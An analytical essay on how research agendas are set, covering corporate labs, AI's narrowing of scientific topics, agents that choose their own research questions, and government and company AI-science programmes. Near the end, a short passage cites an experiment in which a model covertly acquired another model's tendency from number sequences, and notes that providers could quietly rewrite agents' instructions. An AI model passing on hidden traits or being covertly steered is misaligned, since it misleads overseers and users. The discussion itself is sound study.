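Some data support two further explanations. Between 1985 and 2015, citations of corporate science grew faster in rivals' patents than in the companies' own, so companies were increasingly paying for research that their competitors used. Government contracts also changed. During the Cold War, a company that won a research contest could often expect a large contract from the American government to supply the resulting product. That became less likely as contracts awarded without competition fell from nearly 60 percent of federal procurement in 1980 to about 30 percent by the mid-1990s.

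Universities and start-ups replaced only part of what corporate laboratories had done. Venture capital goes mainly to software, digital products and biotechnology, and start-ups struggle with projects that need expertise in several sciences and a factory. *The reorganization of the American innovation ecosystem* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2025) finds that patents now draw less on the most novel science, and that this drop is correlated with large firms' withdrawal from science, especially the physical sciences.

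### How AI research moved into companies

Artificial intelligence is an exception to this retreat. Universities used to do most of the field's basic research, and companies turned it into products. *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) described how companies were taking over the basic research as well. The reason was the cost of deep learning, the technique behind modern AI, which works better with more computing power. Companies had more of it, and according to Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry in AI*, they also had more data and more skilled people. Thompson told MIT Sloan that the research confirmed the worry that academics were being "priced out."

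By 2025 companies had taken over almost all development of leading AI models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 95 notable models released that year, based on a list Epoch AI compiles by hand. Companies made 87 of them, companies and universities together made 5, and universities alone made 1. OpenAI made 19. Since 2014 Google has made 191, while Stanford and Tsinghua, the most productive universities, have made 26 each.

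Universities still produced 68 percent of AI publications in 2024, compared with 11 percent for companies. Academics can still choose their own questions about AI and publish the answers, unless the work requires training a model as large as OpenAI's. DuPont and AT&T had moved into science that universities neglected, whereas universities were already studying AI but could not afford the computing power to keep up with the field.

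### What frontier labs stopped publishing

The companies that took over the field have also become more secretive. In 2020, about half of notable models came with open training code. In 2025, developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models and made it open source for 4. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size, amount of training data or training time for several of their largest models.

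The number of papers from industry among each year's 100 most-cited AI publications also fell, from 19 in 2022 to 6 in 2024. The 2024 figure may still change as citations accumulate. It also seems to leave out work that companies did with universities, since Google alone contributed to seven of that year's 100. And a company can publish fewer highly cited papers without changing what it lets its researchers publish, for instance if its best researchers are busy with products. The missing training code is better evidence of tighter control, because the developer of a finished model has the code and chooses not to release it.

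Secrecy affects which questions scientists study, as well as how widely their results spread. Peers can't influence research they never see, and a scientist at a secretive company has less to gain from impressing outsiders and more from impressing her managers. Outsiders also can't as easily tell which questions the company has already answered, so they may repeat its work or miss research opportunities that its results would have revealed.

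### Could frontier labs become the next Bell Labs?

The blog essay *The Next Bell Labs* asks why the 21st century has no equivalent of Bell Labs and what it would take to build one. Today's AI companies resemble Bell Labs in some ways. Bell Labs had physicists, chemists and metallurgists work together on the transistor, and Google Translate similarly needed computer scientists, chip designers and database engineers. Google DeepMind worked for years on AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. IFP, a think tank, notes that no ordinary research grant could have paid for that work. Frontier labs also take on problems with no obvious customer, such as the open questions in mathematics that OpenAI works on.

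IFP nevertheless doubts that such companies will fill the gap, because they put products and shareholder value first. History supports this doubt in one respect, since AT&T's customers had no alternative and its regulators let it recover the cost of research, while frontier labs compete with each other for customers. In 2025 OpenAI, Google and Alibaba each released more than ten notable models, and no company had a market share close to AT&T's 85 percent. Google comes closest to the old pattern, because its profits from search advertising can fund research that earns nothing for years. OpenAI and Anthropic have relied on investors, who expect a return and can refuse to invest more.

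Other conditions are more favorable. A company that sells general-purpose AI has some use for progress in almost any field, much as a diversified manufacturer did, because a result in chemistry or mathematics can improve its models or advertise them. This could protect it from Xerox's mistake. Universities lack the means to do some of the most important work, as they did when the first corporate laboratories opened. Governments could also bring back guaranteed contracts, although these would shift research toward what governments want to buy.

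AI companies' secrecy weakens the comparison with AT&T. Bell's scientists published their work, and a 1956 decree let anyone use the patents the labs had accumulated. A similar decree today would open an AI company's patents but not its unpublished methods, training data or processors. Free patents would do little for a university that couldn't afford to train a model, just as the 1956 decree did little for AT&T's competitors while AT&T controlled the network.

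Lower costs could lead even companies facing competition to fund more curiosity-driven research. If automation makes an open-ended project a hundred times cheaper, a manager could approve it with much less protection from competitors. Only about one in 20 Bell Labs employees worked in research, and a frontier lab could give the same share of its research compute to questions that its staff or agents found interesting.

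Kelly gave his scientists freedom partly because AT&T could afford it, but also because he needed people like Bardeen, who could have gone to a university instead, and he believed they worked best when they found their own way. Frontier labs still compete for such people, who therefore have some say over how the labs use their computing power. If agents take over their work, a company will have to decide how much computing power to set aside for undirected research without anyone threatening to resign over the decision.

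## Publication data: does AI use narrow the range of topics?

Many university researchers still choose their own questions, and some have used AI methods for decades. If AI changes researchers' choice of topics even when nobody directs them, their papers should show it. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024; final version in Nature, 2026) looked for such a change in 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025. It found that scientists who use AI have more successful careers, but that papers using AI cover a narrower range of topics than other papers.

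### Measuring the range of topics

The papers come from biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. Hao and colleagues left out computer science and mathematics, where researchers develop AI methods as well as use them. To find the papers that used AI, they trained BERT, a language model, on titles and abstracts, starting with examples from eight AI journals and conferences. When they checked the model against experts' labels for 1,320 papers, its F1 score, which accounts for both missed papers and false alarms, was 0.875 out of 1. The model identified 310,957 papers that used AI, or 0.75 percent of the total. Most of them used older techniques for finding patterns in data, such as support vector machines and image-recognition networks, though some recent ones used language models.

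A second model turned each paper into a point in a space with 768 dimensions, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. For each discipline, Hao and colleagues drew 1,000 AI papers at random, found their average position *c*, and measured how far the most distant paper lay from it:

- knowledge extent = the largest value of ‖*p* − *c*‖ among the papers *p*

They did the same for 1,000 papers without AI and repeated the comparison 1,000 times. The median extent was 4.63 percent smaller for AI papers. The gap appeared in all six disciplines and in more than 70 percent of the 200-plus subfields.

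This measure depends only on the paper farthest from the average. Suppose five papers lie along a line at 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, so the average and the extent are both 4. If the middle three all moved to 4, the extent would stay the same even though most of the papers had bunched together. Hao and colleagues therefore also calculated entropy, which falls when papers bunch together, and found that it was also lower for AI papers.

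The 4.63 percent reduction in the range of topics attributed to AI adoption comes from comparing papers that use AI with papers that don't. It does not measure how science changed after AI was adopted. More than 99 percent of the papers are in the group without AI, so a field could cover as wide a range of topics as before even if its AI papers cluster in one part of it.

Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas (2026), in *When AI Meets Science*, found similar clustering by another method. They used a language model to identify research methods in the abstracts of 227 million works. In most of the 46 fields, the share of works on the five most common topics was about 20 percentage points higher among works that used AI. The clustering may not be specific to AI, because any new instrument may first be used on the few topics where it fits best.

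### Why scientists gain while a field narrows

According to Hao and colleagues, scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received nearly five times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it took an estimated 7.33 years to lead their first project, compared with 8.70 for the others.

Much of this gap reflects who adopts AI. Hao and colleagues matched scientists who started using AI in their third year with others who had similar numbers of citations up to then. By their tenth year, the adopters were getting 24 percent more citations a year. In a similar match on earlier output, adopters published about 10 percent more papers. These smaller gains may still partly reflect ambition or resources that didn't show in the early record, but an advantage of that size would give a young scientist a good reason to use AI.

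Hao and colleagues think the topics narrow because AI works best where data are plentiful. Across 1,883 topics, AI use was more common where papers mentioned data more often. The correlation rose from 0.24 before 2015 to 0.43 since 2023. Mentions of data are only a rough measure of how much data a topic has, since papers that use AI probably mention data whatever their topic. When Hao and colleagues compared only topics with similar amounts of data, AI papers still covered a narrower range, so plentiful data cannot be the whole explanation.

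Scientists can gain from a change that narrows their field. Suppose a field has ten topics, with ten scientists on each, and everyone publishes one paper a year. AI then triples output in the two topics that have large data sets. If nobody changes topic, those two produce 60 papers a year and the other eight still produce 80. The two topics' share of papers rises from 20 to 43 percent, even though no topic gets less work than before.

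But each of the other 80 scientists could triple her output by moving to a data-rich topic. If half of them do, the two data-rich topics produce 180 papers and the other eight produce 40. The field now publishes 220 papers instead of 100, and nobody publishes less than before. But people who needed answers from the other eight topics lose out, because those topics get half the work they used to. Myers's estimates suggest that few established scientists would move so readily, but newcomers can start in the data-rich topics without leaving another topic.

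Papers that cite the same AI paper cite one another 22 percent less often than papers that cite the same non-AI paper. Hao and colleagues call this pattern "lonely crowds" and think it leads to more overlapping work. If so, AI weakens the mutual adjustment that Polanyi admired.

A less worrying explanation is that a useful method attracts citations from people in unrelated subjects, who have little reason to cite one another. Hao and colleagues' own data fit this, since an AI paper and the papers that cite it cover a range about 3.5 percent wider than their non-AI equivalents.

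### More novel papers, but less variety

Ding, Lawson and Shapira (2026), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?*, reached a more favorable result. They compared 697,551 papers that used AI with 430,165 that didn't, all from 2004 to 2024. They measured novelty by whether a paper's reference list combined journals that are rarely cited together, and by whether its title or abstract introduced a phrase that later papers reused. After adjusting for field, year, team size and other differences, they found that papers that used AI were 16.1 percentage points more likely to rank in the top tenth for unusual journal combinations and 5.0 points more likely to introduce such a phrase.

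The size of the advantage depended on how researchers used AI:

| Use of AI | Added chance of ranking in the top tenth for unusual combinations | Added chance of introducing a new phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Applying an existing model | 19.1 points | 2.3 points |
| Adapting a model to a problem in the field | 12.0 points | 10.2 points |
| Developing new AI methods | 10.3 points | 7.3 points |

Ding and colleagues concede that papers using existing AI models may owe their advantage in combining journals largely to a mechanical effect. A paper that applies image recognition to cell biology has to cite both computer science and biology, whether or not its question is new. Counting new phrases avoids this problem, and by that measure using existing models adds very little novelty. Before any adjustment, 17.9 percent of papers that applied them introduced a new phrase, compared with 22.4 percent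 of papers without AI.

These results are compatible with those of Hao and colleagues, who measured how far a group of papers spreads out rather than how unusual each paper is. Suppose a hundred teams use image recognition to study scans of the same organ. Each paper may cite an unusual mix of journals until the practice becomes common, but all hundred are on nearly the same topic. In both studies, ready-made tools seem to help researchers connect existing knowledge more than open new subjects. Researchers could find out whether these tools cause most of the narrowing by measuring the spread of topics separately for papers that adapt AI and papers that merely apply it.

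### After ChatGPT

Only about 4.8 million of the papers in Hao and colleagues' study date from 2023 or later. They show the same patterns, though the evidence is weaker. Language models may well have different effects from earlier AI methods, because a scientist can use one to read, write and program in almost any subject without having a large data set of her own.

Some studies do find scientists ranging more widely. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studied 2.1 million preprints posted up to June 2024. After scientists began writing with language models, they cited more books, and slightly newer and less-cited work, than similar scientists who had not. Reading more widely doesn't necessarily lead scientists to study a wider range of questions, but *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language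 model era* (Zheng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found a change in what they published. Among 775,323 mostly biomedical scientists, the share who published in a field new to them rose from 30.4 percent in 2022 to 35.5 percent in 2025, well above the earlier trend. Papers in the major fields also became less concentrated in a few topics.

It is unclear how much of this is due to language models. The scientists whose papers showed the most signs of AI writing were already more exploratory before 2023, but the gap widened afterward. Zheng and colleagues conclude that more exploratory scientists adopted the tools and may then have explored more because of them.

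Grant data suggest the opposite. *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact* (Qian, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined National Science Foundation and NIH awards, as well as confidential proposals from two large universities. It measured how different each abstract was from those the same agency had funded a year earlier. When an investigator's abstract showed heavy rather than light use of a language model, it ranked lower for distinctiveness, by about 5 percentile points among National Science Foundation awards and 4 among NIH awards.

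Because the study compares investigators with themselves, it rules out the explanation that conventional people use the tools more. An investigator might still use a language model mainly for routine proposals. Qian and colleagues also had a language model rewrite abstracts from 2021, which hardly changed the abstracts' distinctiveness, so the effect seems to involve the ideas as well as the wording. At the NIH, heavier use was associated with a success rate about 4 percentage points higher, which would give applicants a reason to keep using the tools even if they did not cause the success.

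Studies of whole fields disagree. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) analyzed 39 million papers in medicine and social science and found that the range of ideas in medicine first grew and then shrank after ChatGPT appeared. But in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) studied the full texts of 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025 and found little sign of a break in trend. Topic diversity stayed flat in physics and mathematics. It fell in computer science, but that decline began well before 2022 and has slowed slightly since 2021. Diversity in the health and life sciences appeared to drop sharply after 2022, but most of the drop disappeared when the researchers removed 105 stock phrases about matters such as licensing and authors' roles.

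Bekkerman and colleagues measured the average distance between randomly chosen pairs of papers. On their scale from 0 to 1, nearly all pairs score close to 1, because two random papers have little in common. A few crowded topics would barely change this average, so the result is better evidence against general convergence than against crowding in particular topics. For now, the evidence that AI papers cluster is much stronger than the evidence that whole fields have narrowed.

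### What publication records miss

Studies that rely on abstracts to identify AI use count many AI users as non-users. Castro-Torres and colleagues checked about 348,000 articles from the journal PLOS One and found AI methods in 7.6 percent of the full texts but only 2.1 percent of the abstracts. This miscounting probably makes the two groups look more alike than they are, unless researchers who mention AI in their abstracts also choose different topics from other AI users.

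Publication data omit unpublished work. A database of papers could include the mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI released in October, but not the rest of the problems it gave its model. It would also miss what companies keep secret and much of what researchers try without success. Bao and colleagues found that the share of abstracts reporting no null results (findings of no effect or no difference) grew after ChatGPT's release, reversing an earlier decline. Scientists may have stopped asking questions that lead to null results, or they may have stopped writing those results up, and the papers don't show which.

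The biggest gap in these data is that they provide almost no evidence about agents that do most of a project. Such agents might collect the missing data for neglected topics, which would reduce the advantage of topics that already have plenty. They might also shift research toward whatever they do best, such as problems whose answers a computer can check. Studying the questions that AI systems propose themselves requires separate experimental evidence.

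### Narrowing without anyone in charge

Hao and colleagues tested whether funders caused the clustering by paying for AI only in certain topics. They used 31 million funding acknowledgments, which named 32,437 agencies, to calculate how strongly funders favored AI papers in each topic, then compared that with how common AI was there. The correlation was below 0.1 in every period. The test would miss a preference for AI that was equally strong in all topics, but such a preference wouldn't explain why researchers adopted AI in some topics and not others.

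Researchers choose questions that their tools handle well, so a research agenda can narrow without any funder or firm directing it. A narrower range of topics is therefore not enough to show that the owners of computing power now choose the topics. Letting researchers choose would also not be enough to protect questions on which AI is little help.

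## Experiments in which AI systems choose the question

Owners of computing power might let their AI systems decide what to work on. The systems' preferences would then help shape the research agenda, alongside those of researchers, funders and firms. Experiments in 2025 and 2026 show that AI agents can find a workable question without help, but their choice depends heavily on how people word the instructions.

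### Leaving the question to the agent

People still supply the question for many systems described as autonomous. The "fully autonomous" system in *ScientistTwo* (Pfister, 2026) begins with a problem from a human expert. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026), a person described the area in one or two sentences and an AI agent chose the question. Fujimura reported every run instead of picking the best ones.

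The agent used OpenAI's model GPT-6.1 Sol and followed a set procedure. It began by writing down the three questions it could come up with most easily, which it had to score low for originality. It then listed at least six technologies that had become possible since about 2024 and looked for people outside computer science who could use them to answer a question they couldn't answer before. From these it wrote at least a dozen more questions, dropped those that failed a series of checks, and sent the best five to another model for criticism. Using its own judgment, it scored questions for impact, novelty, non-obviousness, generality and unpredictability, and chose the one with the highest total. It then did the study on a laptop, wrote a paper, and revised it after a model from another company reran the analysis.

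The agent completed all five runs without any research advice from people. It wrote 77 candidate questions, all about society or the environment. The most common subjects were the environment (17), disasters and water (14), and food and agriculture (12). The studies it chose included one on mapping small wetlands and one on how well published forecasts show the chance of several places being very hot at once.

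The agent discarded some candidate questions because similar work already existed or the answer followed from a definition. It dropped others because there was no public record to check an answer against, or because it couldn't get the data or software. In one run, it gave up the second-highest-scoring question, whether software that separates sounds preserves faint bird calls, because it had no access to the software. Whoever controls access to a model or data set can therefore rule out a question without knowing that anyone has asked it.

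The agent kept returning to the same material, although no run could see another. It listed AlphaEarth, a dataset derived from satellite images, in all five runs and used it in four of the chosen studies. The last two studies both used the same American wetlands inventory. Fujimura attributes this partly to the procedure, which required recent technology, public outputs and public records for checking. Scientists who use AI also concentrate in areas where data are plentiful, so agents that choose their own questions may strengthen that pattern.

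Two outside AI models judged most of the papers good enough for a workshop and none clearly good enough for a leading conference. They rated the papers low on novelty and generality, and in 19 of their 20 reviews they said the main answer was partly predictable from the study's design. No human experts had evaluated the papers. The runs therefore show that an agent can choose a question it can answer, which is easier than choosing an important one.

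### How one sentence can steer many projects

Fujimura had developed the instructions over 13 earlier runs, changing them each time. Large shifts in topic coincided with changes to the one or two sentences about the area, as these five runs show:

| What the instructions set | Model | What the agent proposed | What it chose to study |
|---|---|---|---|
| No area | GPT-6 Sol | 2 questions, both mathematical | A probability problem about shared birthdays |
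| Computer science, with "AI-era problems" welcome | Claude Opus 5.5 | 9 of 16 about AI or tools for AI agents | Unnoticed errors in the editing tools of coding agents |
| Computer science, for readers who are future AI research agents | Claude Opus 5.5 | 16 of 19 about AI models or research practice | Whether AI agents check results less when the results support their hypothesis |
| Computer science, for researchers and practitioners in the field | GPT-6.1 Sol | 11 of 15 about computer systems, none about AI | A method for searching documents |
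| No field, with a hint to work on societal problems using open data | GPT-6.1 Sol | 14 of 15 about societal problems | Monitoring of long-lasting chemicals in drinking water |

The run with the hint about societal problems provides the best evidence, because Fujimura used the same model and environment as in the previous two runs. Those two runs described the field in nearly the same words and had seven pairs of similar questions between them. With the hint, none of the agent's questions matched any from those runs. But Fujimura also changed other parts of the instructions and never removed the field without adding the hint, so the hint may not account for the whole shift.

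Instructions can also steer an agent by accident. In one of the computer science runs, 7 of 15 candidates were about storage, compression and similar matters. The instructions had limited the agent's storage and computing time, and it seems to have turned those limits into research topics.

Suppose a company gives 10,000 agents the same instruction to look for societal problems they can study with open data. If they respond as Fujimura's did, more than 9,000 projects will be about societal problems, and few will be about problems that lack open data. Myers found that scientists are expensive to redirect, but rewriting a sentence in the agents' instructions costs almost nothing and takes effect in the next run. Outsiders would also find the change harder to notice. The NIH publishes its calls for research, but a company can keep its instructions private, and the resulting papers might seem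 to come from thousands of independent choices.

Instructions can also carry one person's judgment into many projects. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026) argues that automated research tends to settle into small refinements of whatever has worked best so far unless it is given direction from outside. Its system, which studies how four-legged robots navigate, therefore consults a stored record of one researcher's taste whenever it has to choose a direction. Any number of agents can consult such a record, whereas a human supervisor can pass on her taste to only a few students.

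### What six models proposed and what experts kept

AI systems could suggest questions, and experts could make the final choice. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *HybridQuestion* in February 2026, using three American and three Chinese language models. They asked for the ten most important scientific questions for 2026 in fields including physics, biology and AI, and also for the ten biggest breakthroughs of 2025.

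Each of the six models proposed 100 questions, and the models then voted to cut the 600 questions to 100. Next, 30 graduate students and 70 AI agents, whose votes counted equally, cut the list to 30. In the last round, 10 professors and 30 AI agents had ten votes each, and a professor's vote counted seven times as much as an agent's.

In AI, the field the study analyzed in detail, professors and agents agreed more about past breakthroughs than about future questions. Zhao and colleagues measured the gap between their votes with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two groups divide their votes in the same way. In the last round it was 0.209 for breakthroughs and 0.352 for questions. This may be partly because professors disagree more among themselves about the future. All the voting agents were GPT-5 playing people with different backgrounds, so we can't tell from their votes what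 AI systems in general prefer.

The two groups differed most strikingly over how to build common standards for testing whether AI systems are reliable in real use, a question that got seven votes from the professors and none from the agents. Zhao and colleagues suggest that people care more about such practical foundations, while the agents favor theoretical capabilities. One question is weak evidence for that, but it shows how much the voting rules matter. Each professor's vote counted seven times as much as an agent's, so the question scored 49 points, above the average of about 33 for the 30 finalists. If all votes had counted equally, it would have scored 7, below an average of about 13.

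Even with the heavier weight, people could choose only among the 100 questions left on the list. The models had written all 600 original questions and removed 500 of them before any person voted.

### The case against letting agents choose in natural science

The position paper *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, May 2026) makes the broadest argument that current systems will choose questions badly. Its example is the search for solid battery electrolytes. An AI system can propose materials with almost any property a user specifies, but someone must first judge whether poor conductivity, instability or difficulty of manufacture is holding the field back. Bisht and colleagues fear that AI also makes people worse at this judgment by drawing them toward whatever they can easily measure. They call this the McNamara fallacy, the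 habit of treating what is hard to measure as unimportant.

They trace the agents' own weakness to how companies build them. Language models learn from published papers, which leave out most failed experiments and much of the practical knowledge researchers pick up in the laboratory. If several groups have quietly given up on a material, for instance, the training data may not show it. Developers then train the model toward answers that human raters prefer, which tend to be familiar. Adding agents that criticize and rank ideas doesn't solve the problem, because they can only choose among ideas the model has already produced.

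Bisht and colleagues exempt mathematics, where a computer can check a proof within seconds. The evidence fits this exemption. In *Can LLM generate interesting mathematical research problems?*, Chen and Jiang (2026) built an agent that produced 665 research problems in differential geometry, and experts checked many of them. But expert attention can still be scarce. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a system that collected about 6,500 candidate problems from published papers and used automated grading to select 77 results. Experts reviewed only 15 of them, and one later turned out to be already known.

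For natural science, a test in astronomy supports part of the argument. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery*, Mao (2026) had an older model, GPT-4.1, read abstracts published before 2021 and propose 125 questions. Mao found that papers from 2021 to 2026 touched on 96 percent of these questions but answered only 15 percent, hardly more than the 11 percent answered among questions made by filling randomly chosen findings into a template. The model had asked broad questions about popular subjects, and only 5 percent named a particular planet or other object.

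The results improved greatly with a small change, in which a simple program looked for pairs of papers that disagreed and GPT-4.1 only had to turn each conflict into a question. For example, one paper detected a substance in a planet's atmosphere and another didn't. Later papers answered 39 percent of these questions and overturned the premise of 13 percent. This weakens the claim that agents need a fundamentally different design, at least in fields where the evidence is already published. But the method can only find questions on which researchers have published conflicting results.

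Mao's outcomes are also uncertain, because a language model labeled them and two people who labeled a sample agreed only slightly more often than chance. A deeper limitation is that the test rewards questions researchers went on to study, so a neglected question would score badly even if its answer would have been very valuable.

The strongest counterexample is an AI system at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden. Wik (2026), in *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries*, reports that the system could identify biological questions about brewer's yeast, recommend experiments and evaluate the outcomes. Bisht and colleagues had written that current systems have no way to feed physical results back into their models. The Chalmers system did so, though only for a single, very well-known organism. King observes that existing systems usually choose from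 a small set of experiments that people have defined, which also restricts the questions they can investigate.

In medicine, the cost of testing gives people a reason to keep deciding what to test. In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik (2026) foresees AI continuously reviewing hypotheses while scientists choose which experiments to pursue.

### Do different models ask the same questions?

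Thousands of scientists with different training may notice different problems. If agents built on a few models take their place, the range of questions could shrink even if nobody intends it. Bisht and colleagues tested this by giving 12 models from four companies 102 recent papers in materials science and biology and asking for new hypotheses to extend each one. They scored how similar the answers were, with 1 meaning the same.

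For the materials papers, two answers from the same model scored 0.72 for similarity on average, and two from different companies' models scored 0.64. Ten answers from one model contained an estimated 2.9 distinct ideas, and one answer from each of ten models contained about 3.6. Ten hypotheses about ten different papers scored 6.5 on the same measure. Consulting more companies' models therefore added little variety.

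The method follows *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), which found average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82 between different models' answers to open-ended requests. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that such scores are hard to interpret. Two answers to the same request can score about 0.70 to 0.72 even when they express different ideas, as when one might compare time to a river and the other to a thief, because they share a subject, length and style. The earlier study also didn't measure how similar people's answers would be. In a new test, 80.5 percent of the models' metaphors for time included a river, but the river is also one of the oldest human metaphors for time.

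The same objection applies to Bisht and colleagues, since ten scientists asked to extend the same paper in one sentence might also give similar answers. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (Tang and Yang, 2026) is less open to it because it compared AI systems with people. Tang and Yang used five models and five agent designs to generate 219,655 research ideas in 12 fields, starting each idea from five published papers. Within a research area, the AI ideas covered a range 7.5 percent narrower than human papers did. Mixing models widened the range a little, but ideas from different models were still closer together than human papers were. Mathematics was the only field where the AI ideas did not cover a narrower range.

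Only 10.5 percent of the ideas posed a research question that was absent from the five starting papers, while 90.4 percent introduced a new method. The setup may partly explain this difference, since giving an agent five papers seems to imply that it should continue their work. But human papers that cited the same starting papers moved further from them than the AI ideas did.

Four of the five models were fairly small. The fifth, GPT-5.4, produced ideas in areas where human papers were cited about as often as the human follow-up work, a better result than any of the smaller models achieved. But its ideas covered the narrowest range of all, so these results give little sign that better models would range more widely.

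### Where an AI system's preferences come from

An AI system's choice of question can reflect its training data, its developer's training choices or its user's instructions. Each of these influences puts different people in control and has a different remedy.

Training data contain more about subjects that many people have published on. Bisht and colleagues expect this to bias models toward well-known families of battery materials, although they did not test that example. AI companies all train their models on much of the scientific literature, which no single company controls, and this could explain why the models propose similar ideas.

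Similar training methods could also explain it. Bisht and colleagues cite evidence that training on human preferences reduces the variety of a model's answers. A developer can also pass on a preference without anyone noticing. In another experiment they cite, a model picked up a tendency from a second model after training only on number sequences the second model had produced. Comparing the questions a model proposes before and after preference training would help separate the effects of data from those of the developer's choices.

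In Fujimura's development runs, the area of the questions seems to have depended on the instructions, and the country they covered on something in the model. Claude Opus 5.5 replaced GPT-6.1 Sol while the wording about the area stayed the same, and both models proposed almost only societal questions. Both received their instructions in Japanese, but 14 of Claude's 15 questions used Japanese institutions and data, while none of GPT-6.1 Sol's did. Claude was run only once under this wording, so the difference could be chance, and the result doesn't show whether data or training was responsible.

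Instructions are better at changing an agent's subject than at making it more original. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked models for unexpected metaphors, the wording became much more varied, but the estimated number of distinct ideas rose only from 3.3 to about 4, which could be chance. Even a system with no assigned topic follows somebody's idea of what is worth finding. *AutoDiscovery* (2025) describes a system that receives a data set without a goal and looks for results that surprise its own language model. Experts also found 67 percent of those results surprising. But the designers chose surprise as the measure of a worthwhile result, and someone chose the data.

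Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the company providing a model can add standing instructions or rewrite even a carefully written request before the model receives it. They suggest doing this to increase variety, but a company could also do it to steer its customers' agents toward the subjects it prefers.

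## Who directs the large automated research efforts of 2025 and 2026

Governments and companies now run research programs in which AI agents do much of the work. In the largest programs, the funder has picked the area and usually the questions too. Outside scientists have more influence when a funder asks them to bring their own problems, or when they can use a public model.

### The Genesis Mission

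President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025. The program connects supercomputers, AI systems and quantum technologies across the US Energy Department's 17 national laboratories, and aims to double scientific productivity within ten years. Jeannot describes a plan in which AI agents will form hypotheses, design experiments, interpret the results and propose the next step.

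The order required the Energy Department to identify at least 20 challenges of national importance. It listed advanced manufacturing, biotechnology, critical materials, nuclear energy, quantum information science and semiconductors as priority fields. Jeannot, citing the department's list, gives the program's areas as energy, materials, biotechnology, nuclear security, quantum computing and modernizing the electricity grid. The president therefore set the areas and the department chose the challenges within them, leaving the narrower questions to the laboratories and their agents.

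Jeannot argues that an agenda made this way belongs to the institutions that built the program, as they were when they built it, and not to science. His main evidence is that the program leaves out climate science. He thinks the government did so deliberately, since the same administration had downgraded climate research, withdrawn from international climate commitments and moved the Energy Department away from climate work.

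Jeannot is right that the order's list of fields omits climate science. Research on better reactors and grids could still help reduce emissions, but research on reactors doesn't show how the climate is changing. Lack of expertise can't explain the omission, because the department's laboratories have built climate models for decades. The order gives its fields as examples, so the department could still add climate science. The list alone can't prove a motive, but the administration's record makes Jeannot's explanation plausible.

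This kind of direction can be defended on democratic grounds. Taxpayers fund the laboratories, and voters can replace a president whose priorities they dislike, but they have no say over a peer community. Even Bush wanted his agency to answer to the president and Congress. Scientists also have interests of their own, as when eminent biologists kept fields to themselves.

The democratic case is strongest when a government chooses broad areas of research and weakest when it leaves out particular subjects. An executive order needs no vote in Congress, and few people choose a president for his position on quantum computing. A government may also avoid a subject because the answers would be inconvenient, just as a ranking of harmful foods would have been inconvenient for the sugar industry.

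Jeannot's deeper worry is that the infrastructure an administration builds outlasts its priorities and limits its successors. That seems overstated for supercomputers, which a later government could switch to climate models fairly quickly. The worry is more convincing for specialized instruments and trained staff, and most of all for missed observations.

Jeannot also expects the program's industrial partners, which include Nvidia and OpenAI, to favor questions that suit computers and have commercial value. OpenAI's account of such work, *Advancing the next era of national science* (2026), presents frontier AI as a way to compress decades of scientific progress into years. Jeannot gives no example of a partner changing one of the challenges, so for now this is a prediction based on the partners' incentives.

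### ARIA's call for AI scientists

The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) chose the area, AI systems that can carry out a whole research project, and asked applicants to supply the problems. Rowstron (2025) explains in *Why we're exploring AI Scientists* that each proposal needed one problem that the team was confident its system could solve and one that the team expected it to struggle with. ARIA wanted to learn the limits of current systems, especially whether they could work out why an experiment had failed and design a better one.

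ARIA planned to fund five or six teams. It received 245 applications, more than for any of its earlier calls. According to ARIA's *AI in Science*, the agency doubled the budget from £3 million to £6 million and funded 12 projects, about one application in 20. Projects receive an average of £500,000 for nine months.

The winning teams' topics include Alzheimer's drugs, cancer vaccines, battery lifetime, and quantum dots (tiny light-emitting crystals) for displays. The applicants chose these topics, yet they are close to the fields of the Genesis Mission. The call's rules may partly explain this. Applicants needed a working system and a problem it could make progress on in nine months, which ruled out anything that depends on years of observation. ARIA also chose the winners, and the 233 rejected proposals may have covered a wider range.

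Requiring a hard problem was still a useful precaution. Otherwise, a team that wants to show off its system will propose only what the system already does well, and the narrowing that Hao and colleagues found in published papers could appear in grant proposals too.

### OpenAI's mathematical problems

Outsiders have found it harder to influence which problems OpenAI chooses. In early August 2026 it released ten mathematical results produced by AI, and some mathematicians accused it of research misconduct, as Howlett reports in *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*. On August 28 it began training a new internal model. By September 21, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, that model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem and more than 100 other long-standing problems, a pace that surprised the company's mathematicians.

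OpenAI then began consulting an independent advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. The group advises on how to review and communicate results, and OpenAI still chooses the problems.

On October 6, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts covering 372 problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that the manuscripts fully solve 63 percent of the problems and solve special cases of another 27 percent. Ninety of the problems are among the 500 that AI systems ranked as the most important open problems in mathematics. The model solved about 9 percent of the roughly 4,000 problems it received, compared with 45 percent in an earlier announcement, perhaps because OpenAI had chosen the earlier set more carefully.

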